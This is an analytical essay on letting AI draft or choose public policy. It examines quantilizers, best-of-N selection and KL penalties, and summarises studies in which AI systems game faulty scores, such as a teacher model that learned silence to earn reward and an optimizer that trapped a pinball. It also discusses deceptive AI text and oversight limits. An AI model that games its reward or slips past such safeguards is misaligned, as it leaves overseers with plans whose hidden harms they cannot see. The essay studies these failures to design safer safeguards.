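Neither model favoured proposals from its own maker, so the bias seems to be towards AI-style writing in general. Human reviewers also gave the AI proposals their lowest marks for feasibility, timelines and awareness of risk. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a much smaller bias when people wrote with AI help. GPT-4.1 scored these proposals 0.18 points above ones that people wrote together, while human judges saw a difference of only 0.04.

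This weakens the argument that adding AI-written options to a human menu can only help. If the city's AI had a bias of nearly a point and chose the plan it scored highest, it would often pick its own plans over better human ones. The human plans would still be on the menu, but the AI would rarely choose them.

### How people feel about it

Approving of a text is also different from approving of the process behind it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) describes an experiment in which 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Each tried three methods: joining a discussion with AI agents, having an agent interview them and speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. An AI wrote the final policy in every case.

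Most people preferred to speak for themselves. Being represented by an agent came second, closing 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. The study had no version in which people wrote the policy, so it can't show whether they would have preferred a human-written menu. But it suggests that people mind having no part in the discussion more than they mind AI writing the text. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a different study, in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

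### Governments that have announced AI drafting

The United Arab Emirates has publicly gone furthest toward having AI draft laws. In April 2025 it announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones, according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), and created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run the project. In January 2026 the UAE Government (2026) published a white paper describing a "digital twin", a live copy of the country's laws and the data about them. The twin would propose amendments and simulate their effects on the economy and society, much as Berdoz and Wattenhofer's AI would do with its world model. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* adds that people would set the limits for AI drafting, and that the system would monitor each new law against defined metrics. Here too, the monitoring would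 miss any harm that the metrics leave out.

On 20 November 2026 the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the system would find gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reported that the government hopes to release it next year and to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The country has no record yet of how laws from this system turn out.

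A federal decree-law followed in December. According to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026), it bars AI from taking over the decision-making powers of government authorities and requires human review of AI-generated decisions and recommendations. But it exempts tools that only generate content or make suggestions and can't act on their own, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026). A simple drafting tool would probably be exempt.

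In the UAE's plan, the AI writes proposals and people decide which to adopt, the reverse of having an AI choose among human proposals. Officials remain answerable for what they adopt. They also have to find any flaws in a text they didn't write, and a much faster process may leave them less time to look.

### Approval and hidden costs

The main reply to this evidence is that people's approval of a plan doesn't show that it has no hidden drawbacks. Residents might endorse the flood-basin plan for its low rents, since they know no more about the basin than the AI does. Training an AI to win approval could make the problem worse, because the AI would favour plans whose faults people don't notice. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts and may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement.

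Anthis and colleagues first had AI agents representing simulated people write policies on AI swarms in 1,000 deliberations. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. When the researchers changed the task to dividing a fixed budget, where more money for one priority meant less for another, disagreement appeared. Approval of a policy that doesn't state its trade-offs is therefore especially weak evidence.

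Koster and colleagues come closest to answering the reply, because they measured how much players gained. But they were looking for a larger surplus, whereas a test for hidden costs needs a harm that the AI's score omits and the players can't see.

Their game could be adapted to provide one. Suppose each rule also affected a groundwater reserve that neither the score nor the players' screens included. People would write 100 rules and an AI another 100. The experimenters would then choose from each set in three ways, at random, at random from the top-scoring tenth, and by highest score, and measure the groundwater lost. If the AI's rules did more damage even when chosen at random, the problem would be having the AI write them. If they did more damage only when the highest score won, the city could let the AI write rules as long as it didn't pick the highest-scoring one.

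A game can include only harms that its designers thought of, so real policies would need trials too, with inspectors who had no part in designing the score. If a disaster does 1,000 units of harm and an AI-written plan gains 50, the acceptable disaster rate is 5%, and about 60 such policies without a disaster would rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. If the worst disaster does 100,000 units of harm, the acceptable rate falls to 0.05%, and the trial would need about 6,000 policies.

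## A middle course: sampling from a model of human proposers

Someone who wants people to write the policies may still find that they propose too few. If a city receives only 12 housing plans, its AI can't draw from the top 1%, because a single plan is more than 8% of the total. A generative model, an AI trained to produce new examples resembling the ones it learned from, could write 10,000 plans like those that residents, parties and experts tend to propose. The top 1% would then contain 100 plans.

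A model could also supply the probabilities that a plain list lacks. If only one resident in a million would think of the flood-basin plan, a good model of the residents would give it about that probability, even after someone had submitted it.

### How the sampling works

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on an online forum, calls this a natural way to build a quantilizer. For a governing AI, engineers would train the model on past proposals and the problems they addressed. The city would then describe its current problem and have the model write 10,000 plans. The AI would score them all, keep the 100 with the highest scores and pick one at random.

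Wahi discusses best-of-N sampling, which takes the highest-scoring of N samples. This method is a maximizer, but it chooses from a new random set of plans each time, so a flawed plan can win only if the model happens to generate it. Suppose the model generates the flood-basin plan once in a million tries, and the plan outscores everything else when it appears.

| Method | Chance of adopting the flood-basin plan | Average hidden cost |
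| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Random draw from the top 100 of 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Best of 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |

The post expresses doubt about the whole approach and argues that searching more samples finds better plans and stranger ones at the same rate, including text that no human would write, such as the work of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. The table also depends on how often the model writes the flood-basin plan. If the model writes it far more often than people would, the protection shrinks accordingly.

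### Close to the model, far from the people

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how that can happen. It studies a common way of training language models, in which a developer takes a base model that only predicts text and trains it to earn a high score, while limiting its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. The limit should stop the AI from doing things the base model would hardly ever do. But the developer trusts the people whose text the base model imitates, and the base model only approximates them.

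Suppose nobody in the city would ever propose demolishing every school to free up land, but the model assigns that plan a probability of 1 in 1,000. An AI that copies the model exactly has a divergence of zero from it, and the people's divergence from the model is only about 0.001. Yet the AI's divergence from the people is infinite, because the AI will sometimes choose a plan that they would never propose.

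Cohen and colleagues prove that more training data does very little to solve this, at least for an ideal learner. A Bayesian imitator considers many hypotheses about how people behave. It gives more weight to those that are simple and have predicted people well, then averages their predictions. One hypothesis might be that residents propose sensible housing plans. Another might be that they do so until the river first runs dry, and from then on propose whatever gets the highest score. Both fit every past proposal equally well, because the river has never run dry. The second takes more bits to write down, so it starts with less weight, but past proposals can't reduce its weight relative to the first.

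If the odd hypothesis takes 10 more bits to describe than the first, it keeps about a thousandth of the first's weight; if it takes 30 more, it keeps about a billionth. The number of extra bits can be fairly small, because "do whatever scores highest" is a short description even when the resulting plan is complicated. An AI optimizing for a high score can then wait for something unprecedented and follow the odd hypothesis with only a modest increase in KL divergence. More data rules out only events that have already happened, and it would take an extraordinarily long time to run out of simple events that haven't.

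Drawing at random from the top 1% is safer than a KL limit, because it can't make any plan more than 100 times as likely as the model does, while a KL limit restricts only an average. The random draw has a divergence of 4.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An AI restricted only by a KL limit of that size could adopt a one-in-a-million plan 38% of the time. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a related result: if very large scoring errors are common enough, an AI under a KL penalty can reach an arbitrarily high score while the true value of its actions stays about the same as the base model's.

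However, the factor of 100 applies to the model's probability, not to the actual probability that people would propose the plan. If an unprecedented drought led the model to give the flood-basin plan a probability of 1 in 1,000, the draw could select it 10% of the time, even if real residents were as unlikely as ever to propose it.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a language model, Mixtral, wrote conversations between a teacher and a student. A second AI took over the teacher's lines and was rewarded for the positivity of each student reply, which another model rated from 0 to 1. The second AI could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

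The AI learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tended to produce a silent student and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the AI used much of it at the start to establish the silence. Continuing the silence then used almost none of the budget, since Mixtral assigned a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. The AI also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it preferred Mixtral's own teacher to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time.

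A divergence of ten nats from Mixtral is enough for the AI to always do something that Mixtral would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep responding to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The AI's behavior had therefore probably moved further from that of real teachers than from Mixtral's.

Lengthening the conversation without raising the total budget didn't make the silences less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats it made them more frequent. A per-word limit on divergence that looks strict can therefore still permit a large change over a long text, such as a housing bill of several thousand words.

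The experiment produced a rude teacher, which is much less serious than a ruined city, and the proof assumes an unrealistic ideal learner. The experiment didn't test the claim that the highest-scoring behaviour is usually simple to describe. But it did show an AI finding a simple, unlikely behaviour in its base model and amplifying it, which is the step the argument most depends on.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about the residents that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of these hypotheses rules out the residents ever building on the basin, the flood-basin plan gets a probability of zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones,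 an AI that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people being imitated.

In the city's case, the system would ask for help by going back to real proposers when circumstances were new, and would then choose among their policies. Requests for help become rarer as the imitator learns. But nobody yet knows a practical way to compute this imitator, even approximately, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

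### When the predictor is too good

A more accurate model causes a different problem. A model that predicts one council member very well might assign nearly all its probability to the plan she has promoted for years. Almost all of 10,000 samples would then be copies of that plan, and the AI would have little to choose from.

A worse predictor would produce more variety, but the variety would come from its own errors. *PoliticalSim* (2026), a simulation of lawmaking with AI agents, illustrates how much the choice of model can matter. Simulated bureaucrats proposed how much of a policy to carry out. When they ran on Qwen3-14B, their proposals clustered at the optimal amount and at a third above it. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they began by proposing to carry out almost none of it.

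Predicting a group gives varied plans because people differ, but if each of 100 proposers is sure to submit one particular plan, a perfect model of them produces the same 100 plans that the city could get by asking. To produce more options, the model has to simulate other people who might have taken part, or circumstances that might have been different. A citizens' assembly suits this well because its members are chosen by lottery, so a model could simulate thousands of other assemblies that the city might have had. For a single proposer, the model could vary what they had read recently, since people often fail to propose a plan only because it didn't occur to them. Someone would still have to decide which variations were reasonable.

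### How well models imitate proposers

Models can imitate individual politicians fairly well in short texts. In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the past tweets of members of Congress and had it complete newer ones from their first 20 characters. For 16 of 100 members, a statistical test distinguished generated tweets from real ones no better than it distinguished two sets of real ones. Generated tweets about 13 pieces of legislation also predicted members' votes with a median accuracy of 87%, though assuming that everyone voted with their party was sometimes more accurate. Writing a housing plan is much harder than completing tweets or predicting votes.

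Models are worse at reproducing the range of what a group would say. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a game in which players choose a number from 11 to 20. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by contributors to New York Times debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, but only 3.4% of the models' were. When asked for essays that differed as widely as possible, a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people made and 67.8% of those that only one person made.

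Depending on the model, 40% to 52% of the arguments in these more varied essays matched nothing the human writers had said. This is evidence against the idea that sampling keeps an AI within the range of what people propose. However, each debate had only about five human writers, and five more might have made some of the unmatched arguments.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) criticizes an earlier study of uniformity in AI writing for using answers to unrelated prompts as its comparison. That criticism doesn't apply to Kim and colleagues, who compared people and models on the same question. The paper also reports that better prompts reliably increase variety. This suggests that a city could get more varied samples from its model, but variety alone wouldn't make them resemble what residents would write.

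### Recent work on best-of-N sampling

Generating more options can make the result worse. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment with 25% noise in the preference ratings, about as much as real raters disagree, in which results got worse once the system chose from more than 16 answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the results of best-of-N get worse after N passes a critical value. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. They offer a way to find when to stop, but it requires examples whose true quality is known. To use it, a city would already need to know the hidden costs of some plans.

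Several newer methods allow a larger N. Huang and colleagues limit how far the selection can drift from the reference model, which writes the options, and prove that their method doesn't get worse as N grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove a similar result when the aim is to beat the reference model's typical answer as often as possible.

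Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict how the scoring model represents typical answers internally. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the system subtracts a multiple of the error from the score. They tested this "caution" on school mathematics and on a harder set of reasoning problems:

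| Selection by | Mathematics, best N | Mathematics, N = 512 | Reasoning, best N | Reasoning, N = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Score and caution | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On the reasoning problems, the system did best when it ignored the score and chose the most typical answer.

These methods reduce the damage from a faulty score, but they don't correct differences between the model and the people it imitates. Huang and colleagues assume that the score is fairly accurate on typical samples from the reference model, as do Sriraman and Block, and both groups measure closeness to that model. Yu and colleagues train their network on the model's own answers, so it would accept a plan that the model often writes but no resident would write. A city could instead train the network on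 real proposals, which might catch such plans.

Staying close to what humans would propose can also exclude good plans. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports experiments in which a penalty strong enough to stop an AI from gaming its score often blocked real improvements too. A city that samples thousands of plans to find an unusually good one would face the same trade-off.

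A penalty may also miss what matters about a plan. A contributor to *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a LessWrong discussion, suspects that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences normal. Each clause of a housing bill could look ordinary while the bill as a whole did something no resident would propose. In another LessWrong thread, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader of the paper by Cohen and colleagues suggests checking that a text looks normal at several scales, including in summary. The flood-basin plan would probably pass that check, because its summary describes cheap homes on empty land.

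Developers now rely on these penalties less. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the silent-teacher paper, states that all cutting-edge language models use them. But Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models that by 2026 they were disappearing from the training of models that use tools. One reason is that developers increasingly train on tasks with checkable answers, where a model has fewer scoring errors to exploit. Housing policy questions don't have checkable answers, so a city would need to add its own safeguards to a model trained this way.

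### What a real proposal adds

When someone submits a plan, the city learns that a person who knows the current situation thought it was worth submitting. That person may know something no past proposal mentions, such as that the basin flooded last spring. Local knowledge of this kind tends to produce narrow, specific proposals, and Kim and colleagues found that models were more likely to miss these than broad ones.

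A party's bill also comes with votes, and an agency's plan comes with staff who expect to carry it out. A model can copy the wording of both without that support, and the copy may promise money that nobody has committed. And if a sampled plan fails, there is no proposer to question.

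## Whether the mathematical safety guarantee holds for a menu of proposals

A menu of real proposals avoids the errors of a model that imitates proposers. For a random draw from the top fraction q of the menu, Taylor's quantilizer theorem limits the average hidden harm to the base distribution's average divided by q. The theorem applies to any list of options with assigned probabilities, including a list of bills, but the limit can be too high to protect anyone.

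### The bound and its proof

Let p(a) be the base probability of option a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and c(a) its hidden cost, which can't be negative. An option outside the top fraction q has Q(a) = 0. An option inside it has Q(a) = p(a)/q, because dividing by q makes these probabilities add up to 1. If an option straddles the cut-off, it gets only the probability left over, which is less than p(a)/q. So for every option:

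Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the options gives the theorem:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's average hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the average hidden cost of a random draw from the base (the "base cost"). In the housing example, the base cost is 10, so a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 has an average hidden cost of at most 100, while a maximizer's hidden cost may be 1,000.

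The proof makes no assumption about how the AI scores the options. The limit would hold even if an enemy of the city had designed the score, so the city doesn't need to understand its AI to rely on the limit. But the limit applies only to an average, so the city can still end up with the flood-basin plan. If it adopts only one housing plan, it gets that plan's result rather than the average.

The theorem also covers a maximizer that chooses from an equally weighted menu of N plans, because taking the top plan is the same as drawing from the top 1/N. The limit on hidden cost is then N times the plans' average hidden cost, which equals their total. No single plan's hidden cost could exceed that total anyway, so the theorem gives a city governed by a maximizer no added protection.

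### Why a capped random draw

Suppose the city wants a rule whose average hidden cost never exceeds ten times the base cost, whichever plans turn out to be harmful. All the harm might be in one plan, so the rule can't make any plan more than ten times as likely as it is in the base. Within that cap, the city gets the highest average score by giving the highest-scoring plans ten times their base probability until the probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer with a q of 0.1 does this, which is why MIRI describes quantilization as optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way.

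Carey also proves that if a strategy picks an option with a base probability of zero, its possible losses have no limit. This is the most direct mathematical support for restricting a governing AI to its menu. When the base consists of human proposals, a plan that the AI writes has a base probability of zero, so the theorem sets no limit on the harm it could do. The plan might still be safe, but the city would need some other reason to believe that.

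Other ways of choosing at random lack the cap. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of AI models that control robots, tests a "soft" rule that chooses at random among several candidate actions but gives a higher probability to those with higher scores. If the AI overrates the flood-basin plan by enough, a soft rule will pick it almost every time. With a quantilizer, a plan's probability doesn't depend on how far its score is above the cut-off, so a bigger scoring error can't make the plan more likely once it is in the top fraction.

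### How selective the AI should be

Carey's "robust reward problem" is a way to compare the quantilizer with its alternatives. An option's true value is its explicit reward, which the AI can see, plus an implicit reward, which covers everything the explicit reward leaves out. The designer doesn't know the implicit reward but assumes that it averages at least −k over what human demonstrators do. The reasoning is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will still do it properly when demonstrating the task. A strategy's guaranteed value is its average true value in the worst case that fits this assumption.

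If hidden effects are always harmful, a quantilizer's guaranteed value is the average score of its top fraction q, minus k/q. Suppose the 100 housing plans have scores of 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 99.5, in the same units as the harm, and k, the base level of harm, is 10.

| Draw from | Average score | Limit on hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 plans | 50 | 10 | 40 |
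| Top 45 | 77.5 | 22 | 55 |
| Top 25 | 87.5 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Top 10 | 95 | 100 | −5 |
| Top plan only | 99.5 | 1,000 | −900.5 |

Drawing at random from the top ten plans has a worse guarantee than drawing from the whole menu, even though it looks moderate. The best fraction of the menu to draw from is about √(k/50), where k is the base cost. That is 45% here, but it would be 10% if the base cost were half a unit. If the base cost were 50, the city would do best to ignore the scores and draw from the whole menu.

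A city that doesn't know its base cost therefore can't choose q sensibly. Demski and Garrabrant describe the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as it increases risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure". If officials lowered q from 0.45 to 0.1, the average score of the adopted plans would rise by 17.5 points, but the increase in hidden cost wouldn't appear in the score.

Carey proves that quantilization is the wrong choice under other assumptions about hidden effects. If hidden harm can't exceed a fixed amount but hidden benefits have no limit, either maximizing or imitating the base gives the best guarantee. With the scores above and a worst possible harm of 30, the maximizer guarantees 69.5 and a random draw from the whole menu guarantees 40. If the worst possible harm is 1,000, the random draw has a far better guarantee. If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only imitation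 has any guarantee.

### Hidden benefits

Policies often have good effects that nobody counted, and these weaken the limit. Suppose the average hidden effect of the housing plans is still a loss of 10, but 99 of them each bring a hidden benefit of 50, such as cleaner air. The flood-basin plan must then do 5,950 units of hidden harm for the average to be −10. If it is among the top ten, a draw from those ten has an average hidden loss of 550, up from 100. This is the worst case under Carey's general formula, which sets the limit at (k + (1 − q)b)/q, where b is the largest possible hidden benefit.

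A city could easily make this mistake if it judged past policies by their overall effects, because many small successes can hide the risk of a large failure. It could avoid the mistake by counting only the harms. Taylor's simpler theorem would then apply again, but with a base cost of 59.5 and a much less reassuring limit of 595.

According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Many policy decisions are like this, such as whether to close the borders in an epidemic or rescue a large bank. In such cases, a random draw from reasonable human proposals might do enormous good or harm. Selecting by a faulty score could multiply the harm without preserving the benefit.

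### Choosing the weights

The city could weight proposals equally, by number of sponsors, or by the votes of the parties that back them. The table shows how each choice could affect the housing example if the flood-basin plan has one of the 1,000 sponsors but is backed by a party with 40% of the seats.

| Weights | Weight of the flood-basin plan | Base cost | Limit with q = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
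| Equal | 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 |
| By sponsors | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| By votes | 4 in 10 | 400 | 1,000 |

(For votes, the formula gives a limit of 4,000, but no plan on the menu can do more than 1,000 units of harm.)

Equal weights are simple and hard to dispute, but they give a resident's rough idea as much influence as a bill that took a year to draft. They also let anyone increase a plan's weight by submitting many near copies of it. Weighting by sponsors gives eccentric plans less weight, though a legislator can sign a proposal with little effort or risk. Votes are harder to get, but they measure how many people like a plan, and people tend to miss hidden harms. The flood-basin plan, for example, could be popular because of its low rents.

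Weighting plans by votes can also remove the quantilizer's randomness. Suppose three parties hold 45%, 35% and 20% of the seats, and each proposes one plan. Every plan then has more than 10% of the total weight, so a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 always picks the highest-scoring plan, as a maximizer would.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* describes a text generator with three possible answers, the worst of which has the highest score but appears only 2% of the time. A quantilizer with a q of 0.1 would pick the worst answer 20% of the time and the best answer 80% of the time. Its average quality would be 0.80, compared with 0.74 for a random draw from the generator and 0.40 for a maximizer. But this result depends heavily on the weights. If someone put the three answers on a menu with equal weights, the same quantilizer would pick the worst one every time.

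The weights closest to Taylor's suggestion would be the chances that the council would have adopted each plan without the AI. The limit would then mean that, on average, the AI could do at most 1/q times as much hidden harm as the council would have done. However, someone would have to estimate these chances, and they would be concentrated on a few plans whenever the council had nearly decided.

A council often adopts nothing, so weights of this kind would give a large share to the fallback. That can lower the limit for a given q, but it can also make the AI less selective among the plans. Suppose the fallback has no hidden cost and gets 90% of the weight, while the 100 housing plans share the other 10% equally. The base cost drops from 10 to 1, and the limit with a q of 0.1 drops from 100 to 10. But if every plan scores higher than the fallback, the top tenth of the base now consists of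 all 100 plans, and the AI picks among them at random. To draw from only the ten best plans, the city would have to lower q to 0.01, which would raise the limit back to 100.

### What a random proposal would cost

People usually face the consequences of what they do, but not of what they only propose. An opposition party can promise to abolish a tax without working out which services would have to close. A bill that nobody expects to pass is also a poor demonstration in Carey's sense, because its sponsor had little reason to get the details right.

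Suppose 20 of the other housing plans are gestures of this kind, and each would do 200 units of hidden harm if the city carried it out. The base cost rises from 10 to 50, and the limit for a draw from the top ten rises from 100 to 500. With the scores used earlier, the best guarantee then comes from drawing a plan at random from the whole menu, and even that guarantees a value of only zero, so the AI is useless, at least to a city that wants the guarantee.

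This is too pessimistic if the gestures have obvious faults. A competent AI would notice that a tax plan doesn't add up and give it a low score. The base cost covers only hidden harm, so it shouldn't include harm that the score already counts. The damage comes from plans that look finished but contain an error nobody had a reason to find. The city could reduce the number of such plans by requiring an independent costing, or by accepting proposals only from bodies that would have to carry them out, and either rule would also shorten the menu.

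### Short menus and ties

With only ten equally weighted plans, a q of 0.1 means taking the top one. If one of the ten does 1,000 units of hidden harm, drawing at random from all ten gives an expected harm of 100, while drawing from the top three raises the limit on expected harm to 333. The city could keep the limit at 100 only by drawing from the whole menu. A short menu therefore leaves the AI little room to be selective while still spreading the risk.

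The cut-off can also fall in the middle of a plan. With ten plans and a q of 0.25, the top two each get a 40% chance and the third gets 20%. If several plans tie at the cut-off, Taylor's and Carey's definitions put them in an arbitrary order. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the remaining probability among the tied plans in proportion to their base weights. The limit on hidden cost is the same either way, but the choice of method affects which plans can be drawn. Suppose the AI gives marks out of ten and, with a q of 0.1, 30 of the 100 plans tie for the top mark. An arbitrary order would let whoever sorts the list decide which ten enter the draw, while the 2022 formula would give all 30 the same chance.

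### Flaws that several proposals share

A few plans may carry nearly all the risk and also fill the top of the ranking. Suppose ten developers want to build on the flood basin because the land is cheap, and the low price lets their plans fill the top tenth. The base cost is 100, but the AI is certain to adopt a plan that floods, at a cost of 1,000. The theorem still holds, since 1,000 is ten times the base cost, but the random draw gives no protection because every plan it can pick floods.

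*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes the same problem for AI agents. If many policies get their high rewards from one place where the reward signal is wrong, sampling among them still picks a policy that relies on that error. The paper's solution is to sample among policies that get their rewards from different places. It presents the general version as a theoretical device that no one could run in practice, but officials in a city with 100 plans could do something similar by hand. They could group the top plans by the main reason for their high scores, draw a group, and then draw a plan from that group. To do this, they would have to notice that the ten plans had cheap land in common.

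The paper also proves a guarantee that depends on the share of options with a wrong reward instead of their average cost. If that share is f and rewards run from 0 to 1, a suitable threshold keeps the loss, compared with the best possible result, to at most 1 − (1 − √f)². This bound is 19% when one option in 100 is wrong and about 6% when one in 1,000 is. The result assumes that at least a tenth of the options are truly worth 0.9 or more. It also caps the loss from any one option at 1, so it can't describe a city where one plan does 1,000 times as much harm as another does good.

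### Many decisions

A government makes many decisions, and the limit applies to all of them together only if the total hidden harm is the sum of the hidden harm from each decision. If a random draw causes 10 units of harm on average, then over 50 decisions the average total would be 500 with random draws and at most 5,000 with a quantilizer with a q of 0.1.

Harm doesn't always add up in this way. Suppose the city has three basins and decides separately about the land around each. On each menu, ten of the 100 plans would build over the basin. Losing one or two basins does no harm, because the remaining ones can hold the water, but losing all three does 1,000,000 units of harm. Random draws would build over all three once in 1,000 times, for an average harm of 1,000 units. If the harmful plans fill the top tenth of every menu, a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 builds over all three every time.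 This does 1,000 times the average harm of random draws, although no single decision raises the expected harm by more than a factor of ten. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

To keep the factor at ten for the whole series, whatever combination might prove harmful, the city would have to make the AI much less selective each time:

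| Number of decisions | q for each decision | Share of each menu the AI can rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 50 | 0.955 | 4.5% |

Alternatively, the city could draw once from the top tenth of all possible combinations of plans, which would keep the factor at ten. But every menu would have to be ready at the start, before the city knows what problems next year will bring.

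Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, works on a version for decisions made in sequence. The world moves among a finite number of states, and each action changes the odds of what comes next. Hidden harm depends on the state. A reference policy, such as the council's usual behaviour, spends some share of its time in each state, with later times counting for less. The AI looks for a policy that maximizes this quantity:

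average reward − η × (largest ratio of the AI's share to the reference's share, over all states)

Here η is the largest average amount of hidden harm that the reference policy could cause. The AI can therefore take any actions within a sequence, as long as it doesn't spend much more time in any state than the reference policy would. Kosoy proves that a computer can find an exact solution in polynomial time, so the computing time grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger.

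This could solve the problem of the three basins. If the city's state includes how many basins are built over, and the council's usual behaviour would leave all three built over a thousandth of the time, an AI held to a ratio of ten could leave them that way at most a hundredth of the time. It would have to consider the first two basins when it decided about the third.

However, the method needs information that a menu doesn't contain. The AI has to know the odds of moving from each state to every other, and what proposers would suggest in each state, including states the city has never been in. The description of the state also has to include whatever causes the harm. If the city's records count homes and rents but not basins, a state with three basins left and one with none look the same to the AI, and the guarantee no longer covers the flood.

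A single decision can also remove the protection from all later ones. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under its base distribution. But on a public menu, such a proposal wouldn't be unusual. A resident tired of the city passing over top-scoring plans might propose that the AI always adopt the plan with the highest score, and faulty scoring could place that proposal near the top. The city should therefore keep proposals about the AI's own rules off the menu and let people decide them.

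### Experiments

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three games, each with a score that differed from the real goal. For each game, Carey collected recordings of people playing, kept the top-scoring fraction and trained a neural network to copy it. Carey also trained an imitator on all the recordings and an optimizer to maximize the score.

| Game | Faulty score | What the optimizer did | Recordings | Quantilizers compared with the imitator |
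| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish | 901 | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned over and fell | 3,835 | Much better with a q of 0.01, otherwise about the same |
| Video Pinball | Points, with no penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Somewhat worse |

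The quantilizers beat the optimizer in all three games. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but it clearly beat imitation only in Hopper. Pinball was the only game in which the theorem's assumption held, since trapping the ball could only count against the player, and the quantilizers still did slightly worse than imitation there.

Part of the reason may be that the networks only approximated the ideal quantilizer and learned from a limited sample. The top 1% of 380 recordings is about four games. Hopper had ten times as many recordings, and those that did better on the faulty score also did better on the real one. A city would avoid the approximation error because it can adopt a listed plan without training a network to copy it.

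*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* reports an earlier test on a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four tiles were truly worth 0.9, and one worthless tile appeared to be worth 1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs for a standard learning agent and for agents that picked at random among tiles or routes above a threshold.

| Agent | 1 good tile | 2 good tiles | 4 good tiles |
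| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard learner | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random choice above 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Random choice above 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Raising the threshold made results much worse when there was only one good tile but made little difference when there were four. Results also varied a lot between runs, as expected when an agent chooses at random and then sticks with its choice. This supports a city using a random draw only when the menu has several good proposals near the top.

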